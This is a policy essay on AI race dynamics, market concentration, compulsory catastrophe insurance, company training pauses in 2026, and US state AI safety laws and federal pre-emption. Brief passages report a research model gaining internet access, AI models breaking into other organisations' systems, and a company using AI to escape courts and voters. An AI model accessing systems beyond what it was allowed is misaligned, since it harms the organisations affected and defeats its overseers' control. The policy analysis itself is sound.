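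In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more cautious about consolidation, finding that it can help in some environments. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them.

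Protecting incumbents is only one way to make racing less attractive. Gan finds that if every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the same pace. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals could also use the published work.

Voluntary safety promises may reduce risk less. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan estimates that even if such audits led developers to increase the share of computing power they use for safety work from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because they would also race faster.

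A rule that secures the leader's position might make its competitors more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize but faced a risk of a setback. Players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A game played for small sums is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests a leader's caution might not spread to the rest of the industry.

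### Making companies count harm to others

Compulsory insurance could make a company count harm to outsiders without protecting it from competition. Suppose the law requires a developer to buy €1 billion of cover, and the insurer adds the expected cost of any gamble to the premium. In millions of euros, the developer then declines when:

g < p × (V + 1,000)

With V at €200 million and a 1% chance of ruin, the right-hand side rises from €2 million to €12 million. The developer now turns down a €10 million gamble that it would have accepted without insurance.

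*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues for requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes. It cites studies of environmental damage, including one on drilling, as evidence that "judgment-proof" companies, which can't pay for all the damage they might cause, take too little care and that compulsory insurance can help. The requirement would cover only catastrophes, because customers already punish companies for many ordinary product faults. The article favours a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer of its own.

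The author works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but might benefit from such a law. The plan has practical problems. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one must charge both the same premium, which recreates the problem of flat premiums in US deposit insurance. The cover in the example is only a tenth of the €10 billion of harm in the earlier example. And if the only insurer's experts overlooked a danger, no developer would pay a higher premium for ignoring it.

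For less serious harms, competition may encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates its fees. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. In the model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefits.

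In Tsoy's model, a provider with no competitors may still underinvest in safety, which counts against the idea that a secure market position is enough to make a company careful. A legal minimum raises the provider's spending on safety, but a strict one cuts its profits and could drive it out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the model doesn't show that competition would prevent them.

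### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers slowed some of their work in 2026, as one might expect of companies with valuable futures to protect. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

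In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, to begin the main training run for its next model. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as intended), and it continued smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

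That small effect is consistent with Gan's result that one developer acting alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would. But a pause can be useful even if it barely slows the industry. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, the benefit would depend on how well it did that work.

The pauses are poor evidence on whether protection makes companies careful, because neither company owed its position mainly to rules that kept rivals out. Both slowed down while competing fiercely, so restraint is possible despite rivalry. Their models had also broken into other organisations' systems that summer, even though both companies had a lot to lose.

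Other motives could explain the pauses equally well. OpenAI had just had several embarrassing incidents and was facing questions from regulators. Amodei had publicly called for slower development in September, so Anthropic had a reputation for consistency to protect. Smaller developers may have paused without announcing it, or may have had no training runs risky enough to need a pause. A fair test would need a change that, like the 1880 census, made it harder for newcomers to enter some markets but not others, and records of how the companies already in those markets behaved before and after.

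### What concentration could make worse

Having fewer developers means fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that reaches everyone, such as a pandemic. The chance that at least one does in a given year is 4.9%. To pose the same danger, a single developer would have to be almost five times as likely as any one of the five to cause such a disaster.

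That argument works for disasters that would be just as large whichever developer caused them, but other failures grow with the developer's market share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. If every platform relies on the same agent, as the 100 firms in the earlier example rely on one model, customers have no other agent to switch to or use for repairs.

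A very large company may also expect the government to rescue it. The article calls the resulting carelessness charity hazard. If the company thinks there is a chance q that a rescue would save its future profits, it declines a gamble only when:

g < p × (1 − q) × V

With g at €10 million, p at 5% and a 50% chance of rescue, V must exceed €400 million, compared with €200 million without one. A rule that doubled a company's future profits but also gave it a 50% chance of rescue would therefore leave its behaviour unchanged. The government could weaken the effect of a possible rescue by replacing the managers and wiping out the shareholders while keeping essential services running, provided the company expected this in advance.

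Dependence could also make the company hard to regulate. Officials who rely on one developer's models for their own work would hesitate to order that developer to switch them off. Japan's nuclear regulator failed to insist that TEPCO complete overdue safety work, and TEPCO had far less power than a company that controlled the world's most capable AI would have.

Such a company, or a government that took it over, could also use AI to escape the control of courts and voters. Charter value offers no protection here, because the company might expect more power to increase its future profits, and would then count a disaster for everyone else as a gain.

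A common limit on the speed of AI development would not require fewer developers, but competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Gan would treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model doesn't prove that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. A government could avoid some of the difficulty by setting the limit itself, so that companies would not have to negotiate it. A limit that slows everyone equally would still leave the leaders ahead.

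## How US state AI laws moved from prevention to disclosure

Compulsory insurance and a common speed limit are only proposals, but US state legislatures have already tried to make AI developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had laws on catastrophic risk, but none included such a ban. These laws mainly require the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk and to follow what they publish.

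Some safety advocates think light laws like these make stronger ones less likely. If they are right, legislatures are passing easy laws in place of harder ones, and this crowding out could happen even if compliance took none of engineers' time.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it from theft, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and to be able to shut it down promptly. They would also have needed a written safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before releasing the model, they would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

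If the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. It also could not use the model internally except for training, evaluation or legal compliance, so the ban applied to the unreleased models that are hard to cover under the EU's rules. The developer did not need official approval for a release. As under the EU Code, it first judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, but the state's attorney general could challenge that judgement in court.

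Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the newer law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some costly adaptations | Developers above the same computing threshold, but the main duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
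| Precautions | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Write a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it |
| Shutdown | Must be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | None, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages and court orders | Attorney general can seek a civil penalty |
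| Publication | Safety protocol and audit report, with sensitive parts removed | Framework, and a report with each new model |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have owed $100 million, plus damages, for a first violation that injured people. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million, which a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every eight minutes. But SB 1047's percentage fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while California can fine a large developer under SB 53 just for failing to publish a document.

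SB 53 also makes a company's own promises legally binding. If a developer's framework says it will hold back any model that passes a certain test for biological weapons, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the developer decides what to promise, as under the EU Code. It can also change its framework before the release, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The revenue limit lets well-funded start-ups with no sales avoid the framework. They still have to publish basic facts about their models and report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

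### Who supported and opposed the bills

The state Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The committee opened its analysis with a statement from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

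OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on national security risks should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, also opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that she thought the bill was well-intended but would harm US innovation. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* describes weeks of competing lobbying by big tech firms, celebrities, billionaires and AI workers before the veto.

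Newsom then asked a group of researchers led by Li to propose new safeguards. SB 53 adopted key elements of the group's report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The report also recommended outside audits. One version of SB 53 required them every year, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the enacted law does not.

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic backed the bill, and OpenAI accepted it after it passed. It required little new work from companies that already published safety frameworks.

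### The false-security argument

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

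The point about small models is sound, since cheaper models can catch up with the leading ones within months. But it is a reason to cover small models too, and the veto left models of every size without the bill's safeguards. SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027, although the $100 million cost limit would have stayed.

SB 53 is open to the same objection. It uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, yet Newsom signed it. He could reply that people expect less from a disclosure law and so are less reassured by it. Legislators also wrote in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

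Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, criticized Newsom's preference for regulating uses. He argued that developers must make a powerful system safe while building it, because nobody can enforce limits on use against all its users, let alone against the system itself. The same model may answer a shop's customers and help someone attack a power grid, so regulators can learn little about the worst it can do from the setting in which a company sells it. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier for them.

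Newsom's message also gives some support to the idea that common harms compete with rare ones for politicians' attention. He pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" of AI. But legislators passed SB 1047 in the same session, so the common harms had not kept them from addressing catastrophic risks.

### New York starts from California's text

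New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it.

*California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) suggested that other states might use SB 53 as a template. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later used it to weaken the RAISE Act. She opened negotiations by proposing to replace almost all of the bill with California's wording, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State New York, 2025). *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) says she had reportedly threatened a veto otherwise.

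Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 in return for amendments that dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The amendments also excluded models trained to imitate a larger one. City & State New York points out that selecting companies by revenue instead of computing cost also exempts Chinese developers, which tend to earn less.

The sponsors won some things back. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and developers must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" them. Developers will also fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without another law.

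Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed alignment with California because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules and create "clearer expectations" for companies. Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Here the wish for predictable rules coincided with weaker protection against catastrophe. Predictability alone didn't require weaker protection, since New York could have copied California's definitions and kept its own release ban. IAPP also reports pressure from the technology industry, which had reasons to dislike a release ban in any state.

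### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It has the same core as the other two laws, but it also requires an annual independent audit of each large developer from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one.

| | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
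|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Fine for a first violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Fine for later violations | Up to $30 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House unanimously. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to the radio station Rewind 93.5, legislators responded to concerns, including some of Anthropic's, by clarifying who could be an auditor and what an audit should include. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

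The audits will check whether a company follows its own framework. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything in its framework, pass the audit and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world". SB 1047's auditors would have had to assess compliance with the bill itself, including the duty of reasonable care, so a company could not have passed merely by following an undemanding framework.

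### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting the three states' AI safety laws, but the White House, federal agencies and members of Congress had made several attempts to override them.

In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an order setting up a task force to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that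 in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws alone.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

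Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. But in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of that version.

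Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide which law is stronger. Suppose the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours and no audits, while a state allowed 15 days but audited every developer. If a court compared the laws duty by duty, the state might keep its audits but lose its deadline. If it compared them as a whole, the state could keep or lose both. Illinois has tried to protect itself by accepting compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal audits are at least as rigorous. That condition would not help if Congress overrode the state law outright.

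### The case against a light first law

Safety advocates who distrust these laws worry first that the public will mistake a published framework for a safeguard. A voter who hears that the state now regulates catastrophic AI risk may not learn that the developer decides what risk is acceptable. Newsom's argument about false security can also be made against the law he signed. The argument is plausible, but politicians, at least, did not become complacent. In September 2026, after all three states had acted, some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The break-ins by AI models that summer had probably alarmed them more than the state laws had reassured them.

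A second worry is that passing one AI safety law may reduce the political will to pass another, because legislators have limited time and a governor who has signed one can say the job is done. The best evidence comes from New York, where California's SB 53 gave Hochul a respectable alternative to the release ban. Bores said that some in the industry were presenting the California law as the ceiling on AI safety. But Newsom had vetoed a similar ban when no lighter law existed, so Hochul might have rejected New York's even without SB 53. In both states, the legislature was willing to pass a ban that the governor would not accept.

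The laws also risk making existing company practice the legal standard. In SB 53 (GovBuddy's copy), California's legislators stated that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all reported enough. As with the EU Code, requiring the practice mainly affects companies that lag behind or might drop it. It does little to improve the leaders' practices, and they can keep building more dangerous models as long as they describe what they are doing. The legislators also acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they left out SB 1047's general duty to take it.

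None of this shows that a light law is worse than no law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model shows how a weak safety standard could backfire, but no one has measured this effect in California, where SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The law lets developers use a system card (the safety document they already publish with a new model) as the required transparency report, so complying probably takes little time away from searching for rare failures.

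### Misdirected rules and concentrated power

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of short invented stories about what could go wrong if heavy regulation passes, meant as patterns rather than predictions. Its argument is sometimes stronger against heavy laws than against light ones.

In one story, an engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks have missed. Her manager orders her to stop looking because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and the regulator won't approve it until she fixes that. In another, a small team can't get permission to use computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work inside, while defence companies and large AI developers get permission because the forms were designed for the kinds of requests they make. Both stories are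 about misdirected rules, which send effort to whatever the regulator can easily recognise.

Alice's problem depends on a regulator that approves releases and mixes common faults with rare dangers. None of the three state laws does either. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems, came closer, although it did not require approval before release. In May 2026, before courts had ruled on challenges from xAI and the US Justice Department, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. If the old law had been keeping specialists from work on catastrophes, that work should now grow at companies it would have covered, but nobody has published evidence of this.

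The essay makes a separate argument about concentration, using a story in which the government bans training large models without a licence. Open-source developers have to stop, and everyone buys from a few companies whose profits double. Those companies end up supplying food, housing and policing, and dictating policy to the government. Even perfectly targeted safety tests would not prevent this, because the harm comes from restricting who may build models.

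The two arguments call for different remedies. Better-aimed duties would help Alice, while exempting small and open-source developers would limit concentration. SB 53 partly provides such an exemption through its revenue limit. SB 1047 had no revenue limit, but it didn't require a licence, and its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. A company that took reasonable care could still have released a model for anyone to download, though the liability might have discouraged it.

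### Whether disclosure leads to stronger law

Other safety advocates see disclosure as a starting point. Bores said the negotiations in New York had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step". *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement published by the New York State Senate, called RAISE "a new floor". On this view, officials who have never regulated AI need reports, staff and practice before they can enforce stricter rules, and the reports may reveal problems that persuade legislators to adopt such rules.

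In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) makes a related case for tax credits, government purchasing and prizes that reward safety work. Volvo made three-point seat belts standard equipment in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. Arbel argues that rewards could likewise help AI developers find out which safety measures work, so that later laws can require specific ones. Good practice could also become the standard of reasonable care that courts use in negligence cases. This would address the worry about locking current company practice into law, but only if some companies keep improving.

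The record from 2025 and 2026 supports each side in part.

| Earlier step | What came next | Effect on the next law |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Faster incident reports and a new office, but Hochul used California's text to remove the release ban |
| California's and New York's laws | Illinois's SB 315 | Added yearly audits |
| Colorado's AI Act | The 2026 replacement | Weaker |
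| State safety laws | Federal bills | Audits in the June draft, but also a freeze on state laws |

Illinois is the best case for the view that lighter laws are a first step toward stricter ones. MultiState predicted in January 2026 that safety advocates would next push for audits, and six months later Illinois required them. The Secure AI Project had sponsored California's SB 53, which did not require audits, and then helped shape the Illinois law, so it continued its campaign after the lighter law passed.

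But each addition has strengthened disclosure without restoring prevention. Illinois will know more about whether developers keep their promises, but it still can't forbid them to release a dangerous model that their promises allow. On the first-step view, lawmakers will eventually use the information to pass such a ban. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, so little of the evidence meant to justify a stronger law is available yet. The summary may also contain little information, because the law's definition of an incident probably excludes many near misses.

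Some early laws directly block later ones. California's SB 53 stops its cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the subject to the state. That may do little harm, since few cities could supervise an AI developer, but a federal freeze would do much more. Arbel says that rewards for safety "foreclose nothing", but that would not be true of a disclosure law with a three-year ban on anything stronger.

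### Shared complaints and different remedies

Safety advocates and accelerationists agree about several faults in these laws. Both doubt that a well-written framework proves a model safe, and both see that thresholds based on size can miss a small, dangerous developer. TechNet and Wisor also both complain that auditors have no settled definition of a safe model to check against.

TechNet wants national standards and certification in place before private auditors are required to judge safety. Wisor wants outsiders to judge the risk itself and whether a model is ready for release, which would give auditors more discretion. Many accelerationists would replace the state laws with one light federal standard, or rely on general law and punish harm after it occurs. Safety advocates reply that punishment after a catastrophe comes too late, and that a federal standard should be a minimum.

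Their disagreement about whether AI could cause a catastrophe explains most of this. If a duty doesn't improve safety, people who think the danger is remote want to remove it, while people who think the danger is close want to strengthen it. A tax credit for safety research could appeal to both, since it doesn't slow anyone down. Arbel notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team only 1% to 2%. A credit would make such a promise cheaper to keep, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model that its safety team thought dangerous.
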